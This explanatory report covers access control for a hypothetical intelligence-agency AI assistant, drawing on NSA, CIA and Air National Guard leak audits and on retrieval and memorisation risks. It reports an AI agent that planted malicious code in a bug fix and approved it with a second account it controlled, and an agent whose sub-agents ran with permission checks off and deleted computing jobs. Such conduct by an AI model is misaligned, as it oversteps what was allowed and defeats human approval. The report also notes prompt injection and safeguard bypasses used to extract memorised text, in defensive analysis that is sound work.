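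The 0.46% figure also assumes that an honest approver always stops a bad request, which is a more serious weakness. If approvers catch only one bad request in ten, each person's chance of getting away with misuse falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, and the chance of at least one success falls from 9.5% to 8.6%. That second figure would fall to 4.9% if they caught half, and to 1% if they caught nine in ten. So the benefit depends almost entirely on how well approvers examine requests. These figures leave out deterrence, which may be considerable, since a would-be thief doesn't know how carefully a colleague will read the request and will leave a record either way.

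An outside attacker who steals one administrator's password can submit a request but can't approve it. To get access, the attacker also needs a second account or an approver who believes the request is genuine.

### Why approvers say yes

Most requests are legitimate, so approvers learn from experience that careful reading is usually unnecessary. If the assistant's twelve administrators each make five requests a working day, their approvers handle about 15,000 a year. Suppose each administrator has a 0.1% chance per year of making one malicious request. Approvers would then receive a malicious request about once every 83 years on average, or once in 1.25 million requests.

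People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this in an experiment based on airport baggage screening, published as *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading access requests is a different task, and a malicious request may contain nothing visibly wrong, but there is little reason to expect people to do better when malicious requests are thousands of times rarer.

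Some organisations ask employees to approve logins through a message on their phones. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users approve the first request they receive for a login they did not attempt. An attacker with the passwords of 100 users would therefore have about a 63% chance that at least one would approve the first request. Many companies have since made users type in a number shown on the login screen, which someone who isn't logging in cannot see.

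Programmers who use AI agents now face this problem too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. But approving every request without reading it would have led to the same decision 93% of the time.

How fast approvers work also matters. In 2006 SmartBear published a study of 2,500 code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines of code an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells code review software, and the fast reviewers may have been reading simpler code. Still, an approver with 60 requests to clear in a morning is likely to miss problems too.

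None of these studies measured approval of access to secret files or model weights, and an officer who could go to prison for a leak may take more care than someone tapping to approve a request on a phone. An agency can measure how careful its own approvers are by planting fake bad requests among the real ones and counting how many they refuse, which is the rate its protection depends on. Airport screeners already face a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting requests also makes bad ones less rare. The agency could require approval only for copying weights or opening the most restricted files, which would leave approvers with a few requests a week and time to read them.

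### A second person who can't judge

Even an attentive approver is little use without the knowledge to recognise a wrong step. The command to copy a file to a backup server can differ from the command to copy it to a thief's server by only a few digits in an address. The nuclear rule requires each person to be able to recognise an unauthorised step, but many computer systems require only that the second person have a clearance. Microsoft had this problem with its "digital escorts", cleared staff who entered commands for foreign engineers and often knew less than those engineers.

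Even trained reviewers miss many problems. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers did not reliably do better. The reviewers knew they were looking for flaws, unlike someone approving routine requests.

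Software can help the approver understand a request by translating it into plain language. Instead of a line of code, the approver could see that the command will send 800 gigabytes to a machine the agency registered yesterday. An AI reviewer might also help. Anthropic has Claude assist with routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but a malicious requester could hide a prompt injection in the text it reads. It should therefore add a warning to the human approver's screen and not count as the second person.

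### Collusion and second accounts

NIST's guidance suggests rotating the people who share approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation separates pairs who are used to working together, but it has less effect in a small group whose members all know each other well, and it gives someone looking for an accomplice more colleagues to approach. Selecting approvers at random for each request is better, because a conspirator can't predict who will be chosen. The agency must also stop requesters from cancelling and resubmitting a request until an accomplice is selected.

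Someone who plans to misuse access may not need a willing accomplice to get a second approval. A trusted senior colleague can tell a junior approver that the request is urgent, that the director wants it done and that the paperwork will follow. An approver who agrees on that basis has not checked the request independently. It helps if approvers come from another team and can refuse without their own manager hearing about it.

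An even easier way around two-person approval is for one person to control both accounts. Whoever runs the login directory can create the second account and make it an approver, and the log will show that two people agreed. AI agents can do the same. In July 2026, during a British government test of AI models' hacking ability, an agent with internet access tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project that nobody had told it to attack. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account that it controlled to approve the change, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

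The remedy is to protect the list of approvers as strictly as the files. Adding an approver or issuing a new security key should itself need two people, with the key handed over in person. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* sets out a related rule that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records, so that someone who could invent an approver can't also erase the evidence. When an AI agent makes a request, someone other than the person who started the agent must approve it, because the agent is acting for that person and the two count as one party.

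### Emergency bypass

Some emergencies leave no time to get a second person's approval. If the assistant starts showing secret reports to the wrong analysts when only one administrator is on duty, that administrator has to be able to shut it down alone. Under the older wording of the American control, given in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current wording is less permissive and requires organisations to consider the risk of needing two approvals in such cases when they set up the control.

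Organisations often keep the password to an emergency or "break-glass" account in a sealed envelope or a safe. Using the account sets off an alarm, and afterwards someone reviews every command and changes the password. These measures reveal misuse but don't prevent it, so they may not deter an insider who plans to leave the country before the review.

An attacker can also create the emergency by disabling the approval server, which gives honest administrators a reason to open the envelope. The attacker may already have access to their computers when they do. Accidents can also give administrators a reason to open it. In an outage like the NSA's in November 2026, approvers might not be able to log in at all.

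The agency can limit the danger by separating actions that make the system safer from those that expose data. One person should be able to shut down the assistant, cut its network connection or suspend an account, because a mistake would interrupt service for only a few hours. Copying the weights should need a second person's approval, since it can almost always wait until a colleague is available. A small office with only one administrator on duty may have to let that person act alone on other matters, in which case the Missouri standard calls for extra personnel checks and auditing instead.

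Some bypasses of approval rules begin as a convenience and then stay in place. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring didn't cover the agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. An agency needs a list of every exception to its approval rule, with an owner and an end date for each. Without one, it may learn of a bypass only after it has caused damage.

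### What AI developers do with their weights

AI companies, some of which supply the models that spy agencies use, publish more about this control than the agencies do. In its 2023 post, Anthropic called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. It first issued its safety policy that same year (Anthropic, 2023), and the October 2024 revision set out a narrower plan for the weights. Under that plan, the company would end permanent high-level access, grant temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, and give researchers tools to work without touching the weights directly.

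Anthropic began requiring a second person to approve access to its model weights in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a set of protections it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get the second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says the control makes one stolen account less likely to expose the weights and leaves the security team fewer access sessions to watch.

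Two-party approval is less about stopping dishonest employees than its name suggests. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people who neither have permanent access to the systems that process model weights nor can request temporary access. Anyone who can request access through the two-party system therefore counts as a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard does not aim to stop. Anthropic made this exclusion explicit on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

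Requiring a second approver still gives some protection against insiders with a plausible reason to handle the model weights, because the approver can refuse and the log records who made the request. But Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop such an employee, and a security agency that copied the design could not claim that it would stop the insiders the agency fears most.

The control has changed little since. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it covered weights and other sensitive resources, and that users of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour. The next report, in August, still listed two-party approval among ten main controls. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether approval is one of them. The company had acknowledged in 2025 that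 it still needed to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a similar combination of protections for unreleased weights, including multi-party approval, multi-factor login and detailed logging. It doesn't specify who approves access or how long it lasts. Weight security is common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in the policies of 11 developers, but that category is much wider than two-party approval.

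It is also hard to check whether the companies meet their own standards. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the company probably falls short of its promise to withstand corporate spies. Anthropic has had outside auditors examine its design, and says their suggestions improved it. Neither Anthropic's reports nor OpenAI's framework gives the share of bad requests that approvers refuse in tests, which would show how well approval works.

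Anthropic's newer plans put more weight on watching what people do after they get access. By January 2027, Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists two candidate pilot projects that would have helped approvers more directly: continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a system in which even researchers reach models only through a software interface, never through the raw weights. The second would have left far fewer requests to approve, but in April 2026 the company chose two other projects.

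## What insider leaks and audits show

Outsiders get most of what they know about how well security agencies' access controls work from investigations after leaks and from inspectors general, who audit American government bodies from within but also report to Congress. Three leaks have the fullest public record. Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA in 2012 and 2013, a CIA programmer stole the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard posted secret reports online in 2022 and 2023. None of these leaks involved an AI system, but all three men maintained computers or wrote software, so their access resembled that of the people who would maintain an agency's AI system.

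### The NSA's 40 measures

*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, is the main public account of what the NSA did after the Snowden leak. According to the Inspector General, Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which came to include 40 measures to tighten control over computers and data and to watch staff more closely. The NSA's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that 34 were complete.

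Congress asked for an independent check, and between January and July 2016 auditors examined the seven measures they thought mattered most for controlling privileged users. They visited the agency's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. Because they did not pick the measures or sites at random, their results can't be used to estimate a success rate for the whole programme.

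| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | Tiers limited administrators' access according to their tasks |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into tiers and removed rights that some did not need |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | Partly effective | Three of the four sites had unlocked server racks |
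| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly effective | Some high-risk administrators did not have to use it |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Ineffective | It did not cover all of them |
| Fewer privileged users | Ineffective | The number rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Ineffective | The number rose |

Data transfer agents are people with permission to move files on or off a system using removable media such as USB drives.

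The two successful measures were a new design and a count, which a central office could largely complete by itself. The other five required staff across the agency to change their daily work or give up access they were used to.

The auditors found gaps in two-person control at the NSA's data centres. Sites followed consistent procedures for authorising people to enter, but inside, server racks were unlocked and other equipment was unsecured in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Anyone who can open a rack may be able to remove a disk or plug in a device while the second person isn't watching. The auditors also thought the agency did too little to monitor people and equipment once they were in the room.

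Even with every rack locked, two-person control of these rooms would probably not have stopped Snowden. David Sanger and Eric Schmitt reported in The New York Times in February 2014 that he had collected files over the network with a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, so he did not need to be near a server. Stricter limits on who could copy files to removable media, and software that noticed one account fetching documents in bulk, would have addressed his method much more directly. Officials told the newspaper that monitoring at headquarters would almost certainly have caught him but had not yet reached the Hawaii site, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Three years after the leak, auditors judged three measures ineffective, including monitoring and the limit on data transfer agents.

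### Cutting a number that nobody had

In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate much of their work. This was the agency's boldest promise after the leak, and the audit shows how hard it would have been to check.

The NSA did not know how many privileged users it had when Snowden left. Officials told the auditors that the first figure, produced in June 2013, came from a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. Staff also kept the list of data transfer agents by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. In a 2017 post, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the journalist Marcy Wheeler on these missing records (Schneier, in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*). Wheeler wrote that someone at the NSA might have made the lists unavailable, or that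 they might never have existed, either of which would suggest to her that the agency had something to hide. She also wrote that an adversary might have made them unusable to obscure who else could take files. No public evidence shows a cover-up or sabotage, and neglect could also explain the missing records. Whatever the cause, an agency without reliable lists can't identify everyone who had the same access as a leaker and might need to be investigated.

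The NSA then tried to reset privileged access. Between July and September 2013, it revoked this access from one group of users and made them apply by email, with a justification, to get it back. It did not do this to its other privileged users. According to its own records, it finished reducing the number of privileged users in July 2013, although people were still reapplying until September. The auditors repeatedly asked for the totals before and after the reset, but officials could not supply them. Using emails that gave the number at various dates, the auditors found that it rose steadily after the reset.

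The same thing happened with data transfer agents. In early 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted the role to request it. The number of requests was below the agency's earlier estimate, which officials admitted they could not substantiate, and the agency counted the difference as a reduction. The total then rose for the next 12 months. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had really been to identify and vet the agents. That aim is sensible, but the agency had reported the measure to Congress as a reduction.

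The 90% cut could still have happened. "Privileged user" is a wider category than "system administrator", and the NSA finished a count of its system administrators the month Alexander spoke. Every total in the published audit is also blacked out, so the rise could have been slight, and the number in 2016 could still have been lower than before the leak. The audit does show that the agency declared two reductions complete without a reliable starting figure for either.

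Making everyone reapply was still worth doing because it removed dormant rights and gave the NSA a usable list. But access builds up again as people join new projects, unless rights expire or people must give up an old right for each new one. For the assistant, the agency would do better to generate its list of privileged accounts from the login directory every night than to rely on a file on someone's desktop.

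### The NSA's defence

The NSA accepted all the recommendations but disputed how the auditors had described its work. According to the draft, the deputy chief information officer had said that the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks. The head of the technology directorate asked for a phrase such as "sense of urgency" instead, arguing that after June 2013 the agency had to limit the danger quickly and could not plan everything first. The auditors agreed that events had been moving fast but kept the sentence. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, by which time it had reported most of the measures complete. In some cases staff documented their work only after reporting it as finished.

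Urgency is a fair excuse for the summer of 2013 but a weaker one for 2015, when the agency gave Congress its total of 34.

The NSA also argued that no single measure can stop every insider, but that its layers of defence together had cut the risk significantly, and it called its progress "a good news story". The argument has some merit, because a thief would have to get past many of the 40 measures and the auditors tested only seven. But layers multiply protection only when they fail independently. At the NSA, the number of privileged users was growing, the monitoring software missed some of them, and some high-risk administrators were not required to use the second login step. All three weaknesses might have applied to the same administrator.

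The agency's plans to fix the problems were also incomplete. Its proposal to extend the two-stage login still left out some system and network administrators, so the auditors asked the agency to respond again.

### Two-person control after 2016

Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) recounts that Alexander introduced two-person access after the leak. In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general published the office's first unclassified overview of its work, and wrote that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. The inspector general listed this among significant recommendations that had been open for at least six months. In total, the NSA had 699 open recommendations, 76% of which were overdue.

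The finding appeared again in 2019. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 repeats it in almost the same words, and the office's report for October 2021 to March 2022 includes it once more, nearly nine years after the leak.

The phrase "not properly implemented" leaves the severity of the problem unclear. Inspectors visited NSA field sites 57 times between August 2014 and December 2020, and the phrase could describe most of those sites or only a few where the problem persisted. It could mean that one person regularly worked alone beside the servers, or that a site followed a good routine but documented it poorly. Headquarters may have fixed the problem in its own server rooms years earlier.

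A staff shortage may be one reason for the delay. In a separate 2021 evaluation of the tool that determines which collection sites should pursue a target, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found too few people to carry out two-person checks consistently. Those checks are a different control in a different part of the agency, but they also require a second qualified person.

Outsiders can no longer tell whether the NSA has closed the gap on two-person control at any point since 2022. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), released in May 2026, gives only the numbers of old recommendations that remain open.

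### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools and began publishing documents about them under the name Vault 7. The agency set up a task force, and part of its report became public after the report was used as evidence in a criminal trial. Sen. Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

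The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the largest data loss in the agency's history. In spring 2016, an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The CIA could not narrow that range because the network had no activity monitoring and kept poor records of what happened on its servers. For the same reason, the CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks made it public a year later.

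The network belonged to the unit that wrote the tools, and its users shared administrator passwords. Any user could reach most of the tools, there were no effective controls on copying files to removable media, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Yet the network had passed its security certification and met every CIA requirement of the time. The agency had secured its main office network years earlier but let units that ran specialised systems largely oversee their own security, because the units wanted speed and freedom to experiment. An AI assistant that an analysis unit built in a hurry could easily end up with the same weaknesses.

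The task force thought that monitoring and proper server records could have deterred or detected the thief and "possibly prevented" the loss.

A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. According to the Justice Department, his managers had already caught him restoring his own administrator rights on a project he had left. They warned him and moved those rights to another division, but he had secretly kept an administrator session open on one server. On April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to get his rights back, copied the backups and deleted hundreds of log files.

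The managers had noticed a warning sign and applied least privilege, if rather late, but they missed the open session. Ending every session when someone loses their rights would have closed that route, and it takes little effort. Logs on a system Schulte could not reach would have preserved the evidence, but they could have stopped him copying files only if somebody had been watching them that evening. Controls on removable media would have made it harder to carry the files out.

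The same network held a better-protected folder, known as Gold, with the finished versions of the tools. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer, easier ones were in Gold. Even if the CIA was right, this is weak evidence that the protection worked, because Gold was also several terabytes in size, which made it harder to export. Size may also help an agency protect model weights, since large models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more.

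The task force added that if the thief had passed the files to a foreign government instead of publishing them, the CIA might still not have known. Something similar happened in Canada, where Jeffrey Delisle, a naval intelligence officer in Halifax, sold secrets to Russia for more than four years from 2007. He carried them off a secure system on disks and a USB stick, and the Canadian authorities caught him after a tip from the FBI. Published leaks dominate the public record because publication reveals them, and they probably make insiders look easier to discover than they are.

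### The Air National Guard leak

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician in an intelligence unit at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. He kept the network running, and he had a top secret clearance because of what the network carried. From 2022 until April 2023 he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, on the chat platform Discord. At first he typed it out, and later he uploaded photographs of printed pages. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

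The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, describes failures of supervision and reporting that had little to do with technology. Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his work and told him to stop. Later they found him asking detailed questions about it, and later still reading it again. Nobody checked his notes. A few people in the unit knew most of what was going on and deliberately did not report all of it to security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

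Reporting Teixeira would have shortened the leak, but limiting his access might have prevented most of it. His unit encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, and they could use the network to read reports unrelated to maintenance. After the Snowden leak, President Obama's review group had recommended keeping administrators out of such reports.

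Night shifts were another gap, because staff sometimes spent hours alone in the secure area and nobody monitored what they printed. A record of print jobs would have had a good chance of exposing the pages the technician printed and photographed, since his job gave him little reason to print intelligence reports. It would not have caught the text he typed out from notes or memory. Requiring two people to be present at all times might also have discouraged him from printing. But colleagues had already watched him take notes in the daytime, and a second person is of limited use in a unit where people don't report the problems they see.

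### Activity monitoring and its false alarms

After all three leaks, investigators and officials called for better monitoring. Activity monitoring software records what each person does on a network, such as the files they open, the searches they run, and whatever they print or copy to a USB drive. It raises an alarm when someone breaks a fixed rule, for example by opening more than 500 reports in an hour. It also uses behavioural models, which learn what is normal for each person or role, and raises an alarm when someone departs from it. An investigator reviews each alarm and decides whether to take it further.

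For the assistant, the records would also include every question and every passage the retrieval system sent to the model. If an analyst of North African shipping began asking about informants in Asia, a behavioural model could detect the change of subject even if the number of questions stayed the same.

The difficulty is that leakers are so rare. Suppose that 10,000 people use a network and one of them is leaking. Each month the software wrongly flags 1% of the honest users, which sounds accurate, and has a 90% chance of flagging the leaker. One per cent of 9,999 people is about 100 false alarms, against an average of 0.9 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is

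true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in every 100 people the software flags have done nothing wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common leakers are as well as on how good the software is.

Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but usually means missing more leakers. The detection rates in this table are illustrative.

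| Honest users flagged each month | False alarms | Chance of flagging the leaker | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 60% | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 30% | 23% |

Even in the last row, about three alarms in four are false, and the software misses the leaker in seven months out of ten.

Monitoring can still be useful despite such figures. If a first check takes two hours, 100 alarms a month come to 200 hours of work, or between one and two full-time jobs, which an agency with 10,000 staff can manage. But if the software flagged 1% of honest users every day, the same checks would occupy 25 people full time. Given these figures, an alarm should lead to a quiet look at the records, not an accusation.

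Combining signals also helps. Suppose the software raises an alarm only if someone both searches outside their subject and copies unusually large amounts, and each signal alone flags 1% of honest users and 90% of leakers. If the two signals were independent, there would be only one false alarm a month, the leaker would set off an alarm 81% of the time, and about 45% of alarms would be genuine. In practice, honest behaviour often triggers both signals at once. For example, an analyst who moves to a new desk searches for new subjects and downloads a lot of background reading in the same week.

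Some agencies and companies plant decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so false alarms are rare. Decoys may work less well with a retrieval system, because it could find one and include it in the answer to an innocent question.

Concentrating on the assistant's twelve administrators takes less work. If administrators are no more likely to leak than anyone else, an alarm about one of them is no more likely to be correct than an alarm about an analyst. But at a false alarm rate of 1% a month, twelve people produce only one false alarm about every eight months, and the agency can investigate each one thoroughly. Before Vault 7, the CIA concentrated its security reviews and training on privileged users, but it counted only those on its main network, which left out the programmers with extraordinary access to the hacking tools.

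An alarm does not help if the person who follows it up accepts a false explanation. According to Sanger and Schmitt, at least once when Snowden was asked about his activity, he replied that he was a systems administrator and had to carry out network maintenance. The answer was plausible because it would have been true for an honest administrator. Investigators can check such a claim against work orders, much as an approver should before granting access. Teixeira's supervisors noticed his behaviour without a software alert and still let him carry on.

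Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. The NSA Office of the Inspector General reported in 2022 that inspectors had found 11 NSA systems the previous year that appeared not to be sending records to the agency's central auditing system. One of them, which held data from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, sent nothing for about 18 months, and about six months of its records are permanently lost. A system that sends no records triggers no alerts, so to the staff monitoring it, it looks the same as a system with no misuse. The agency should treat missing records as a reason for an alert, perhaps by having each system send a test record every day.

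American advice has lately moved towards limiting the damage an insider can do as well as spotting the insider. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on security, issued a new insider threat guide in 2026. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, says the guide emphasises stopping people from exploiting authorised access and gives more attention to access control than before. He recommends that agencies keep an up-to-date map of who and what can reach their sensitive data, check whether people's behaviour fits their work, and block any connection that a role does not need. Illumio sells software that blocks such connections, but the Snowden and Vault 7 cases support his advice, since in both one person had access to far more than the job required.

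AI agents make monitoring harder. Barlet cites a bulletin from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the Pentagon, reporting that 44% of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing. Monitoring software needs both a record of the agents' actions and a baseline for their normal behaviour. An agent may open thousands of files an hour in legitimate work, so a limit designed for people would flag it constantly. If an agency raised the limit to stop the alarms, an insider who sent requests through the agent could take thousands of files an hour without triggering one.

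## Limiting what the AI system can read and do

Limits on people's access are based on the assumption that the person who asks for a file also opens it. With the imagined assistant, an analyst asks a question and software opens the files. If the software can open files that the analyst isn't allowed to, the limits on the analyst no longer protect those files.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run) had permission to write in the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. An AI assistant is riskier than a compiler because it takes requests in ordinary language and may act on text written by people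 other than its user.

### One question, two designs

Suppose the analyst who covers North African shipping asks what has changed at a naval base since March. Four reports in the document store are relevant. Every analyst may read two of them, a summary of satellite images and a translated newspaper article. The shipping desk may also read the third, a log of port calls. Only six people may read the fourth, which comes from an informant in the dockyard.

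In the safer design, the login directory confirms who the analyst is and gives the retrieval system a signed statement of the analyst's clearance and role. The retrieval system excludes every report the analyst isn't allowed to open before searching. It finds three reports, passes the relevant parts to the model and records the search under the analyst's name. The model can't reveal the dockyard report because it never received it.

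In the other design, the retrieval system logs in to the document store with its own account, which can read everything because it serves all 2,000 analysts. The store checks that account's permissions and releases all four reports. The model then writes that crews have been loading missiles at night, which only the informant had reported. If the analyst asks for the source, the answer may contain enough detail to identify the informant. The store's log shows only that the retrieval system opened the file, as it does thousands of times a day.

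Instructing the model not to discuss reports above the user's clearance does not reliably fix the second design. The model may follow the instruction almost every time, but an analyst can try to get around it by asking for a translation or a yes-or-no answer, and even a refusal can confirm that a restricted report exists. Scanning the finished answer for secrets is also unreliable, because a paraphrase carries no classification label.

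The second design is tempting because an agency's reports come from many databases with different permission rules, and copying only the text into one index is easier than copying the rules as well. Checking permissions after the search can also make answers worse. If the system picks the ten most relevant passages and then removes nine that the analyst is not allowed to see, the model has only one to work from. Filtering before the search avoids this but takes more computing power.

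Even the safer design can rely on outdated permissions. If the index copies them only at midnight, an analyst who changes desks at noon can read the old desk's files until then. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It warns that an attacker can exploit an old decision to allow access if the system checks permissions only at startup, and it recommends checking every request when it is made.

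The index needs as much protection as the reports. Retrieval systems usually store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning but is unreadable to a person. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings (a token is a word or part of one).

Even when access checks work correctly, they enforce any mistakes in the permissions. A badly protected file may go unread for years because nobody knows it exists, but a search by meaning can find it in seconds. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* therefore recommends cleaning up permissions before adding data to an AI search index. An agency would also have to check classification labels. In October 2026, the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to help manage classification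 and sensitive information, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. More consistent labels would make retrieval safer. But if the AI labels a report too low, the retrieval system will give it to people who shouldn't have it, and the logs will record each search as permitted.

### Secrets inside the model

A retrieval system can withhold a document because the document is stored separately and labelled. Training a model on the document removes that separation. The training program measures how well the model predicts each next token in the text and slightly adjusts billions of weights to improve the prediction. If the text is distinctive or appears often, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. Software cannot switch off a secret passage for a user with a lower clearance, because the weights do not store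 it as a separate, labelled item.

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes how it usually responds but does not reliably erase what it learned. Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested this on four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8% of the text almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, with no refusals to get past. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but produced 95.8% once they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took much longer to get past and stopped after 4%.

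All four models are now old, and a famous novel is easy for a model to memorise because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. An intelligence report might appear in the training data only once. In a 2025 study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the same novel, meaning it would reproduce a 50-token excerpt from that portion at least half the time, but that even large models had not memorised most books. The researchers could also check the output against the original text, whereas a spy who got a real informant's name and an invented one from the assistant might be unable to tell which was real.

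These differences make an agency's secrets harder to extract than the text of a bestseller, but not safe. Agencies repeat important facts across reports, and developers often train a model several times on the same small set of documents. Insiders may already know a report's opening lines, which extraction usually requires. They can also repeat a request many times. If the model reproduces a passage once in 100 attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

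Differential privacy is the main mathematical protection against memorisation. It adds random noise during training so that no single passage has much influence on the result. For any set of possible outcomes S, and for two sets of training data that differ by one passage, it guarantees that

P(outcome in S with the passage) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Including a particular passage in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance for δ. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so it weakens when a fact appears in several passages.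 If an informant's name appears in 40 passages, the limit becomes 7.4 to the power of 40, which is too high to protect the name.

The dependable rule is to classify the whole model as highly as the most sensitive material in its training data, and to let only people entitled to all of that material use it. The agency has broken this rule if the old reports used to adapt the assistant include any from the dockyard informant, because all 2,000 analysts can then question a model trained on those reports, however carefully the retrieval system checks permissions. The agency could train separate models for separate groups, but it would have to maintain them all. It would usually do better to train one model on material that every user is allowed to see and keep the rest in the document store.

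### American policy on classified training data

In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. At the time, the companies' models could read classified data to answer questions but did not learn from it. The companies would train a copy of the model in approved data centres, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

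These measures would keep the data away from the companies and the public, but they would not control which military users could see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, on the risks. He is more concerned that a shared model would reveal secrets to parts of the department with no right to see them than that the secrets would become public.

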